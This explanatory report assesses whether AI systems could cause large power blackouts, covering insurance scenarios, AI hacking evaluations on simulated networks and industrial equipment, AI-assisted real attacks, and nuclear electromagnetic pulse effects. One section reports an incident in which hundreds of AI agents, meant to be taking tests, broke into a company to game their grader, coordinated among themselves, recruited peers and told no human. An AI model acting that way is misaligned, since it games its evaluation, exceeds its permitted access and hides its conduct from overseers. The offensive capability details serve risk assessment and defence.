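An older and better-known estimate comes from *Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies. In its scenario, hackers destabilise part of the US grid and leave 93 million people without power in 15 states and Washington DC. Insurance Journal gives the cost to the US economy as $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Insurers would pay $21.4 billion in the main scenario and $71.1 billion in the extreme one. The report also predicts more deaths as health and safety systems fail, and disrupted water supplies as electric pumps stop.

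Its blackout is actually smaller than van der Merwe's. Fortune (2015) reported that it lasts about four days, which makes 372 million person-days:

| Event or scenario | People without power | Duration | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 230,000 consumers | At most 6 hours | At most 57,500 |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 50 million | At most about 18.5 hours | At most 38 million |
| Lloyd's and Cambridge scenario | 93 million | About 4 days | 372 million |
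| GovAI scenario | 100 million | About 7 days | 700 million |

The Lloyd's blackout is about half the size of GovAI's but costs more than twice as much, at around $650 per person-day against $140. The difference must come mostly from how each study values the damage. The Lloyd's total includes indirect losses, such as supply-chain disruption, which are hard to estimate. At the Lloyd's rate, a blackout of 100 million people would pass $100 billion after about a day and a half. Van der Merwe's "week" is therefore sensitive to assumptions about cost, although even this shorter blackout would be over 2,600 times larger than the one in Ukraine.

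The Lloyd's result also assumes that the hackers disable about 7% of the generators in the northeastern United States at the same time. That could plausibly start a collapse, because operators plan for the sudden loss of one large element. If the region had no connections to its neighbours and the lost generators were of average size, the frequency formula with H = 4 seconds shows that frequency would initially fall at 60 × 0.07 / (2 × 4), or about 0.5 Hz per second, nearly as fast as in the small-grid example. Connections to neighbouring regions would slow the fall.

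It is less clear why the blackout would then last four days. More than 90% of the generators would still be undamaged, and Spain and Portugal restarted their grids within a day. A four-day blackout would require either a much harder restart or a power shortage that rationing could not divide into small cuts across many customers.

The scenario's most important assumption is that the hackers can reach so many generators. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that only a tenth of the generators they target have to fail, so they must target ten times as many as they disable. That requires the kind of coordination that van der Merwe considers the main limit. The extreme version doubles the number of generators lost, and the cost more than quadruples. Lloyd's and Cambridge estimated what a successful attack would cost the economy and insurers, so their figures are not evidence that anyone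 could carry it out.

### A smaller attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, including one on a large grid that is closer to what hackers have already done. In that scenario, the attack affects about a million customers, roughly four times as many as in Ukraine in 2015. It involves the loss of 3 to 5 GW, only a tenth to a sixth of the demand that Spain and Portugal lost.

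They estimate the risk from each kind of attack by multiplying four quantities:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

They break the probability of success into steps, such as getting into a network and running malicious software there. They estimate how each quantity changes as AI systems score higher on tests of hacking skill. Nine security experts supplied the estimates for one of the nine models, and language models playing experts supplied them for the other eight. A computer drew random values from the estimates many times to produce a range of results.

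In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. The language models tended to predict a smaller effect from AI than the humans did, and with more certainty.

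The formula is still useful because it shows why smaller attacks deserve attention. An attack that does $1 billion of damage and succeeds once in ten years costs $100 million a year on average, the same as a $100 billion attack that succeeds once in a thousand years. If AI makes the smaller attack much more likely and leaves the larger one out of reach, most of the extra risk comes from the smaller one. This is consistent with van der Merwe's preference for a lower threshold, though average yearly damage may understate how much worse one enormous blackout is for society than many small ones.

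### Can one attack work in many places?

A hundred targets are harder to attack the more they differ from one another. Selena Larson, then an analyst at the security company Dragos, told a conference in 2019 that a destructive attack on one site would need highly tailored tools and "would not effectively scale". Tom's Guide's *Hackers Can't Cause Crippling Blackouts, Expert Says* reports that US power plants use different makes and models of equipment, and that many are at least partly isolated from the internet and from each other. Larson said that the hackers behind the 2016 attack on Kyiv had spent months or years preparing software for that one site, and could not easily have used it elsewhere in Ukraine or in other countries.

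This is a good argument against the idea that a hacker could black out a continent from a laptop, but later attacks weaken it. In 2022 Sandworm prepared a new version of the Kyiv software for use against another Ukrainian company, and in 2025 attackers hit more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms on the same day. Neither attack is known to have cut anyone's power, but the attackers didn't have to start from scratch at every site.

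A cyberattack on French supermarkets is a clearer example of an attack that reached many sites. On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers broke into refrigeration controllers in hundreds of stores and remotely started their defrost cycles. Some units heated up to 50°C, food spoiled, and prosecutors opened an investigation that also covers fires in the stores. Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems* reports that the economy minister, Roland Lescure, put the number of affected sites at about 700.

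The stores belonged to competing chains, but many used controllers from the same Danish manufacturer, Danfoss. The company told AFP that most of the affected equipment was old and no longer received security updates, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026). The hackers also targeted systems from at least two other makers, so some variety in equipment did not stop them. Kevin Tellier, a security engineer at the French company Synacktiv, thought the attack was simple enough for a 15-year-old to carry out.

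In November the French government blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Iran denied involvement, according to UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*. Nobody has confirmed that AI played any part. The attack prompted Andreas Stuhlmüller, head of the AI company Elicit, to warn that AI-powered attacks could plausibly hit the power grid within a year, according to Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water*. The article also cautions that breaking into one type of internet-connected controller does not mean attackers could easily take over a grid.

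The French hackers reached more sites in one night than van der Merwe's scenario may require, but those sites were much easier targets. The hackers did not need to combine different skills at each store or understand how the stores affected one another. Each refrigerator they broke caused damage even if the others kept working. On a grid, scattered failures may not affect customers unless enough of them happen together to start a cascade.

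Shared equipment also did not give the hackers access to every store. Carrefour told Infosecurity Magazine that the attack mainly affected 80 of its 6,000 stores, and Monoprix's owner said it had hit 5% of that chain. In the Lloyd's scenario, losing a similarly small share of generators, 7%, is enough to cause the blackout. But those generators are large power stations, and losing 5% of the small devices on a grid would usually matter much less.

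Operators reacted quickly once they knew about the weakness. Four days after the attack, the number of French Danfoss controllers exposed to the internet had fallen by 71% (Poireault, *France*, 2026). An attacker who relies on one shared flaw may therefore manage one large strike but then find it harder to keep the power off for a week. Despite the warning, similar attacks hit retailers in Belgium, Sweden, Portugal and several other countries on the night of 1 November (DomainTools, *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage*, 2026). The authorities have not said who was responsible for them.

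Solar panels and batteries are spreading electricity generation across a very large number of small sites. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a US research laboratory, argues that this can make the grid more resilient, because attackers have to disrupt many more targets to cause a blackout. This holds only if they have to attack each site separately. Many of these devices share suppliers, and companies called aggregators increasingly control large numbers of them together, so an intruder could reach many devices through one company or one shared flaw. Tellier warned that central management of supermarket refrigeration saves money but creates single points of failure, and the same is true of central control over solar panels and batteries.

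## How much of a grid attack could current AI do by itself?

The most capable AI systems can now break into a well-protected simulated office network without human help, and they have taken control of industrial equipment in a laboratory. Blacking out a region would be much harder, because an attacker would have to find weaknesses in software and devices, move through companies' office networks and operate the OT, all at many companies at once. AI systems have improved at each of these tasks in 2026, but the evidence is much stronger for office networks than for OT.

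In 2025, *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* argued that AI tools could already, or nearly, carry out every stage of a cyberattack except the last, in which the attacker does what they broke in to do. On a grid, that means cutting the power and keeping it off.

### Finding weaknesses

Hackers can get into a system through a zero-day, a flaw that its maker doesn't know about. AI systems have become good at finding these. In August 2026, American researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Some had gone unnoticed for more than ten years, according to *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's summary of a Financial Times analysis from November 2026.

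The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, with challenges graded from Easy to Elite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium ones and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. Both did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the grades are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for AI.

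The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures hacking skill by how long a task takes a human expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports that the length of task models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models beat that trend. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed the six longest tasks on every attempt. Those tasks take an expert 8 to 12 hours, and AISI had nothing longer to test the model on.

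This progress may matter less for power grids than it seems, because attackers often don't need a new software flaw. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who helped stop the WannaCry attack in 2017, told the Financial Times that most attackers won't spend money on zero-days if they can get in by tricking someone into giving up a password. Van der Merwe's GovAI study didn't find that a shortage of software flaws limited attacks on the grid.

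### Moving through office networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where attacks can do no harm. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* said in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts.

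With so few attempts, the gain from three to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed an industrial range that the earlier one had failed to complete, so it was probably better.

The models had two big advantages over real attackers. They started with access to the network and faced no active defenders or defensive tools. AISI also didn't penalise them for actions that would set off alarms, which makes a long attack much easier. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting a defender, an attacker would have only a 19% chance (0.95^32) of finishing unnoticed.

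AISI's next range, Zero Energy, was harder. It represents a company doing sensitive research, with strict controls on administrators' accounts, encrypted internal traffic and software that blocks suspicious activity on individual computers. The US security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security. The designers had planted a route for attackers to find in the earlier ranges, but in Zero Energy the models had to work out their own.

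AISI announced the results on 1 December 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest, with 95% confidence, that its true success rate on this range is at least 78%.

| Range | Task | Model | Runs completed successfully |
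|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32-step attack on a company network | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Same | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Same | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | 7-step attack on an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Takeover of a hardened company network | GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
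| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). For comparison, the hackers who attacked Ukrainian power companies in 2015 spent at least six months inside the companies' office networks.

Zero Energy had automated defences, but no security team was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such tasks, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than intended. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results were no evidence that a model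 could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security the NCSC commonly sees.

Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to match these abilities during 2027. Developers can monitor and shut down a model on their own servers, but not copies running on other people's computers.

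### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, as The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* notes. OpenAI defines this level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, quote the definition. A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

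- It can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-protected targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

Zero Energy resembles the second condition because AISI gave the models a goal and no hints. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that this supports OpenAI's view that both versions of Astra are Critical.

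However, a model can meet either condition without understanding the machinery a computer controls. The rating is therefore strong evidence about Astra's ability to break into a power company, but much weaker evidence about whether it could then cause a blackout.

High, the level below Critical, may matter as much for blackouts. A model is rated High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Van der Merwe thinks attackers are limited mainly by their capacity to coordinate work on many targets, so a model that made ordinary attacks easy to carry out in large numbers could worry grid operators as much as one that found new methods.

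### Operating industrial equipment

AISI has one range built around industrial equipment, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck in the office IT part of the range, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with OT. The newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in May, again without active defenders.

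In October 2026 Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consultancy, published results from a test on real equipment in an isolated laboratory that imitated a factory. The laboratory had hundreds of devices, including PLCs, a SCADA system, a motor and a robotic arm. The company gave two leading AI models the boundaries of the networks and general directions, but no engineering documents. The models achieved all eight goals the company set, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the industrial control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

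The models also recovered from mistakes. One tried to change what the operators saw on their screens, but edited the wrong version of the display and nothing happened. It then found the version in use and changed it. It also discovered that one SCADA gateway was already logged in to 14 devices, including every PLC it had identified. An intruder with that access could send commands to the equipment while showing operators false readings.

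Firewalls and barriers between networks slowed the models down, and a setting on one motor stopped them from starting it remotely. But the models often found another way. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal commands. A skilled engineer could have done the same, but the models were much quicker, and one run combined work that used to take several specialists days.

This is the best evidence that AI can go beyond office computers, but it has important limits. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the models had to stop for human approval before exploiting a flaw or moving anything. So Booz Allen didn't test an attack running unattended from start to finish. Booz Allen also sells cybersecurity services, and its findings are preliminary.

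Starting a cascade on a grid is also very different from moving a robotic arm in a factory, which only requires a model to control one machine. The model would have to predict how hundreds of lines, generators and protection relays will affect one another under that day's conditions. An attacker might not need as full an explanation as the investigators of the Spanish and Portuguese blackout did, but would have to work it out before the event and with less information.

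### People using AI against real industrial systems

People have already used AI in real attacks aimed at OT. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations, including the water utility serving the Monterrey area. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports, citing Dragos, that while exploring the utility's office network, Claude identified on its own a system connected to the water equipment as a potentially critical target. The attempt to get into the OT failed. Dragos found that the models invented no new techniques for attacking industrial systems but greatly sped up the use of known ones.

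In August 2026 five US agencies warned of a campaign aimed more directly at industrial equipment. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) says hackers were using AI to write programs for attacking a common family of Siemens PLCs. They disguised these programs as ordinary monitoring tools and looked for poorly protected controllers exposed to the internet. Energy was among the most targeted sectors.

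The agencies said AI had dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to develop such tools. They thought the hackers were studying their targets and practising for later attacks that would disrupt operations. In the advisory, the agencies did not identify the hackers or blame them for any blackout. The Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, reported that experts had told Axios it was reasonably likely that the Iran-backed group suspected of shutting down the British power station was also behind this campaign.

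In both cases people chose the targets and used AI to speed up the work, so the cases are weak evidence about what an AI could do alone. They are good evidence that AI helps attackers get closer to OT, and they suggest that reaching exposed controllers takes less skill than it used to. As with the earlier Iranian attacks on PLCs, though, reaching these controllers doesn't give an attacker control of a transmission grid.

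### Running many operations at once

The best evidence about AI systems working together comes from an attack that nobody ordered. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that can take many actions in a row to complete a task) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be taking tests. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent one.

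About 700 of the group's roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, according to the Center for AI Safety's summary of the two reports. The agents wanted to deceive the software that graded their tests, and believed that Hugging Face might hold information about it. They divided the attack into eight workstreams. In related work on the grading software, one agent gave others different tasks so that they wouldn't duplicate work. Some agents recognised that the humans running the tests had not intended the attack. Some of these refused to take part and others joined after their peers encouraged them, but none of the 1,200 agents alerted a human.

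Hundreds of agents divided up work and kept going without people managing them, which weakens the idea that AI needs human managers to run a large operation. Some agents' activities interfered with others' goals, but this happens in human teams too.

A grid attack would need a different kind of coordination. The agents put most of their effort into one company rather than dozens or hundreds. If one of eight workstreams fails, the others may still produce something useful, but a grid attack that only partly succeeds may not cut anyone's power. The incident also involved no physical equipment, so it doesn't show whether the agents could have operated a substation or predicted the effects of doing so.

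AI could certainly make attacks on many targets cheaper. At GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost on Zero Energy, breaking into 100 similar networks would cost about $17,000. Breaking into real companies' networks would probably cost more, but computing costs are unlikely to stop such an attack. People are already using AI to attack more targets. In November 2025 Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, as Jackson and colleagues recount. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that AI makes small water utilities more attractive targets because it can attack many at once, whereas no single utility used to be worth a hacker's time.

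Staying hidden would still be difficult. To have a 50% chance of going unnoticed in all 100 of 100 companies, an attacker would have to keep the risk of discovery at each one to about 0.7%. Copies of the same AI model might also use similar methods everywhere, so one discovery could expose the rest. Defenders can also use AI to search for intruders.

Running many agents could be more useful once the power is off, because they could keep interfering with repairs at every site. But they could do this only through computers, so they couldn't stop crews from disconnecting the controls and operating breakers by hand, as crews did in Ukraine.

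### The case for scepticism

Many specialists in industrial security doubt that AI will soon cause blackouts by itself. They argue that getting into a control system is easier than knowing what to do there. The security company Kaspersky reviewed about forty attacks on industrial organisations from the second quarter of 2026 and found many attempts to interfere with industrial equipment "timid, lazy, or clumsy", according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*. Malware built to sabotage Israeli water plants could not have worked, because a coding error made it delete itself and the part meant to do the damage was unfinished.

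By contrast, an intruder at an Israeli food producer in the same period changed valve settings in a way that destroyed the refrigeration compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Sending the commands was easy, but the attacker had to know enough about refrigeration to choose damaging ones. Someone attacking a grid would need similar knowledge of power systems, some of it specific to each site.

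TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports a count of just 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025. But AI may make engineering knowledge easier to get. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research company Gartner, told TechTarget that AI can take in technical drawings and process manuals from public sources, so anyone determined enough could learn how industrial processes work. This helps less with a plant's own settings and wiring, which often aren't public. To learn those, an AI would have to steal the documents or explore the plant's network, and exploring makes it more likely to be noticed.

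Mistakes would also do more damage to a real attack than they do in tests. The Booz Allen model that edited the wrong display simply tried again. On a live grid, a wrong command might trip a line and make operators suspicious, or do nothing and leave a record. Sandworm's attempt to attack protection relays in Kyiv in 2016 failed because it used the wrong addresses.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, told the Financial Times that the threat is less serious than people like to imagine but worse than most of them realise. Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, another summary of the article, describes him as one of many specialists who think catastrophe scenarios distract from attacks that people are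 already carrying out with AI.

Lee expects cyberattacks on OT to kill people, and says that Russian hackers could use AI to turn what they learned in Ukraine into larger attacks. HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも* reports that he told a briefing on 20 November that, until about 2021, infrastructure varied so much between countries and industries that attackers had to design each physically destructive attack separately. This implies he thinks that protection has since weakened.

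His view fits the record of real attacks. Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, identified about 7,500 cyber extortion attacks in the first nine months of 2026, and none of the incidents it analysed was fully automated and coordinated by AI. But criminals who want money have little reason to let AI run a whole attack if a person can supervise it cheaply, so these attacks are weak evidence of what AI could do. The Hugging Face incident is also a counterexample to the idea that AI only strengthens human attackers, because no human directed those agents to break in.

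Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, suggested a worst case between Lee's and Amodei's. He described an accidental, runaway attack, like a much more powerful NotPetya, that would involve AI but probably not be fully automated. Such an attack could spread through vulnerable infrastructure around the world without any AI system intending a blackout.

Lee may be right that human attackers deserve more attention now, whatever AI can do. To answer his doubts about AI acting alone, researchers would need to test it on a realistic simulated grid with working protection relays, unfamiliar equipment and a security team trying to stop it. The AI would have to cause an outage without human approval at each step and keep the power off while operators tried to restore it. Success at one simulated company would justify more concern, but a regional blackout would require success at many different companies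 at once. If stronger models kept failing such tests, Lee's position would be more convincing. AISI has said it plans to add active monitoring and real-time incident response to its ranges, which would provide part of this evidence.

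## What would a nuclear electromagnetic pulse do, and could an AI cause one?

A nuclear explosion high above the ground would produce a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a burst of electric and magnetic fields that can reach the ground across millions of square kilometres. The blast would be too far away to damage buildings, but the pulse could disrupt thousands of substations and power stations at the same moment. Hackers, by contrast, have to break into power companies one by one and stay hidden in all of them until they are ready to attack.

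Both sides in the main American dispute about high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) accept that it could black out several US states, but they disagree about whether power would return within days or stay off for months. An AI's main obstacle would be causing the nuclear explosion. It would need a state's nuclear weapon and a missile to carry it, or it would have to get a state to use them.

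### Three pulses

Engineers divide a HEMP into three parts, E1, E2 and E3, which have different causes and affect different equipment.

E1 comes first. The explosion releases gamma rays, which knock electrons out of air molecules in the upper atmosphere. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them emit radio waves. Gamma rays and radio waves both travel at the speed of light, so the waves from electrons at different heights arrive almost together and add up to one sharp pulse. Horton (2019), in *Perspectives on Protecting the Electric Grid from an Electromagnetic Pulse*, told the US Senate that E1 rises in 2.5 billionths of a second and reaches up to 50,000 volts per metre at the worst-affected place on the ground. Randy Horton was speaking for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit whose members include most US power companies.

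E2 comes from gamma rays that have scattered in the air and from others that the explosion's neutrons produce. It resembles the field of a nearby lightning stroke, and its peak is hundreds of times weaker than E1's.

E3 is much slower. The explosion creates a cloud of hot, electrically charged gas, which expands and pushes the Earth's magnetic field aside. The heated upper atmosphere then rises and distorts the field again. A changing magnetic field produces an electric field, so a weak voltage builds up along the ground and any long electrical conductor.

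| Part | Duration | Peak strength on the ground | Main effect on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Rises in 2.5 billionths of a second and is mostly over within a millionth | Up to 50,000 volts per metre | Disrupts or damages protection relays, SCADA and communications equipment |
| E2 | About a millionth to a hundredth of a second | About 100 volts per metre | Little, if protection against surges still works |
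| E3 | One second to several minutes | Tens of volts per kilometre | Drives currents through long lines and transformers |

At its peak, E1 is about a million times stronger than E3. But E1 lasts only about a millionth of a second, and a radio wave travels just 300 metres in that time, so E1 cannot build up along a whole transmission line. It mainly enters electronics directly or through shorter cables, such as those that connect a substation's sensors to its control building. E3 changes so slowly that it pushes current in the same direction along hundreds of kilometres of line, and the small voltages in each kilometre add up.

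### How a weak field causes a blackout

The current that E3 drives through the grid is called a geomagnetically induced current (GIC). It flows along a transmission line, through the transformers at both ends and back through the ground. Suppose a field of 8 volts per kilometre acts along a line 100 kilometres long, and the whole loop has a resistance of 5 ohms:

voltage = 8 volts per kilometre × 100 kilometres = 800 volts

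current = 800 volts / 5 ohms = 160 amperes

A real grid has many connected lines running in different directions, and the voltage also depends on the rock underneath. North American planners use eight volts per kilometre as the reference value for a severe solar storm, which produces geomagnetically induced currents (GIC) in the same way.

An extra 160 amperes matters, even on transmission lines that often carry a few thousand, because GIC flows in one direction for seconds or minutes, while the grid's own current changes direction 100 or 120 times a second. A transformer transfers power through a steel core, whose magnetism reverses with the grid's current. GIC adds a steady magnetisation in one direction. During part of every cycle the two add up and the core saturates, meaning the steel can take on hardly any more magnetism. The transformer then draws large, distorted bursts of current.

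A saturated transformer absorbs far more reactive power than usual. E3 would make many transformers do this at once, pulling the voltage down. This is the opposite of what happened in Spain and Portugal in 2025, when the grid absorbed too little reactive power and the voltage rose out of control. *Measuring and Analyzing Effects of HEMP Simulation on Synthetic Power Grids* (2023) notes that the extra demand can be more than generators can handle while supporting the voltage. *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (2024) describes how the distorted current can also make relays misoperate and can overheat capacitors, which normally help to hold the voltage up. If the voltage falls far enough, relays disconnect lines and generators, and the region loses power.

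Saturation also damages transformers by heating them, because magnetism leaks out of the core into the windings and the surrounding metal. But heating takes longer than voltage collapse. Suppose a hot spot warms towards its final temperature with a time constant of 10 minutes. After t minutes it has completed this fraction of the rise:

fraction = 1 − e^(−t/10)

After two minutes the hot spot is only 18% of the way there, and after half an hour it is 95%. A solar storm can last for hours, so it may be more dangerous to a transformer than an E3 pulse of the same strength. For this reason, Horton warned the Senate against applying his E3 findings to solar storms.

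A voltage collapse can protect transformers, because once relays open the circuit breakers, the GIC has no path to flow along. This only works if the relays still function after E1, and much of the disagreement about how long the blackout would last is about whether they would.

### The tests of 1962 and the storm of 1989

No HEMP has hit a modern power grid. The best direct evidence comes from nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union carried out before a treaty banned them in 1963.

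In July 1962 the United States detonated a nuclear weapon high above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. It knocked out 36 strings of streetlights and set off burglar alarms in Hawaii, about 900 miles away, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*. Hawaii did not suffer a general blackout, but its power lines were short, so the test is a poor guide to what E3 would do to a continental grid.

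The Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons high above Kazakhstan in 1961 and 1962, over land with long lines and cables. According to Power Magazine, the tests reportedly damaged communications, power supplies and safety devices. In the early 2000s Russia gave American researchers some of its data, which suggested that E3 could be much stronger than they had assumed.

Both countries' grids ran mainly on electromechanical equipment at the time. Grids now depend on microelectronics, which E1 can damage more easily, so the tests may understate the danger from E1.

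The most useful evidence about E3 comes from solar storms. In March 1989, a solar storm drove GIC through the grid in Quebec, Canada. *Anthropogenic Space Weather* (2016) attributes the blackout that followed to a drop in voltage that the grid's automatic equipment could not correct. Quebec was without power for nine hours, according to *The Chips Aren’t the Bottleneck. The Transformers Are*, a blog post by elchonan advocating better protection of transformers.

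The same storm damaged a transformer at the Salem nuclear power plant in New Jersey, and photographs of it became a symbol of the danger. So GIC can ruin a transformer, but Quebec's grid recovered from its voltage collapse within a day. A 2008 workshop at the US National Academies found that permanent damage to large transformers was the least understood effect of solar storms on grids.

### Days or months?

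The EMP Commission, which the US Congress set up in 2001, gave the most alarming official assessment. It produced its main reports in 2004, 2008 and 2017. Its *Critical National Infrastructures* (2008) warns that an EMP attack would almost certainly shut down a whole interconnection and might black out 70% of the United States or more. Parts of the grid could stay out of service for months, or for a year or more.

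The Commission reached this conclusion by combining several kinds of damage:

- E1 would disrupt or destroy relays and control systems at many sites at once.
- Without working relays, transformers would be exposed to E3 and to the surges of a collapsing grid.
- Some power stations would shut down in the wrong order and damage themselves, because a safe shutdown needs many controls to work together.
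- Neighbouring regions could not lend crews or restart power, because the pulse would have hit them too.

The Commission also pointed out that automation had left power companies with few people who could run equipment by hand, which is how operators quickly ended the Ukrainian blackouts.

EPRI reached a milder conclusion in April 2019, after three years of research that more than 60 US power companies helped fund. According to EPRI's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects*, E3 alone could black out several states. EPRI did not expect immediate, widespread damage to transformers, because E3 is too short to heat them enough. But it found that damage to electronics from E1 could significantly slow recovery.

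The finding on transformers builds on an earlier EPRI study, which Horton described to the Senate. The study simulated an explosion over each of 11 places in the United States. Depending on the place, hundreds or thousands of transformers received more than 75 amperes of GIC in each of their three phases, the level at which a North American standard calls for a closer look at heating. (The 160 amperes in the example above would be about 53 per phase.) But only 3 to 14 transformers were at risk of heat damage, and they were far apart. In a companion study of voltage, several of the explosions caused a regional collapse, but none caused a nationwide one.

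Older studies disagreed in much the same way. Oak Ridge National Laboratory concluded in 1993 that E3 would not significantly damage large transformers, but the company Metatech estimated in 2010 that it could damage up to 100 of them.

The OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) published a long reply to EPRI from the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group of military, government, academic and industry specialists who sided with the Commission. The two sides started from very different assumptions:

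| | EMP Commission | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Peak E3 field | 85 volts per kilometre | 24 in the earlier study, about 35 in the 2019 report |
| Surge at which relays malfunctioned in tests | 3,000 to 5,000 volts | 15,000 to 80,000 volts |
| Parts of the grid studied | Generation, transmission and distribution | Transmission only |
| Likely blackout | A whole interconnection or more, in places for months | Several states |

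On the 100-kilometre line in the example, an E3 field of 35 volts per kilometre would drive 700 amperes, and one of 85 would drive 1,700. If heating rises in proportion to the current, the larger current would raise transformer temperatures 2.4 times as much in the same time. The Commission derived its E3 figure from the Soviet tests. EPRI took the higher of its two figures from a model built at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the lower from an older model based on Starfish Prime. Horton acknowledged that the older model did not match measurements from tests over land in some respects.

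The disagreement about relays may matter even more. EPRI estimated that E1 would damage or disrupt relays at about 5% of the transmission line endpoints in an interconnection, or 15% with a stronger pulse. EPRI considered this a moderate effect, but the task force disagreed because it would mean failures at thousands of points at once. The task force also complained that EPRI had not named the relay models it tested, so nobody could check how common they were among the million or more relays in use.

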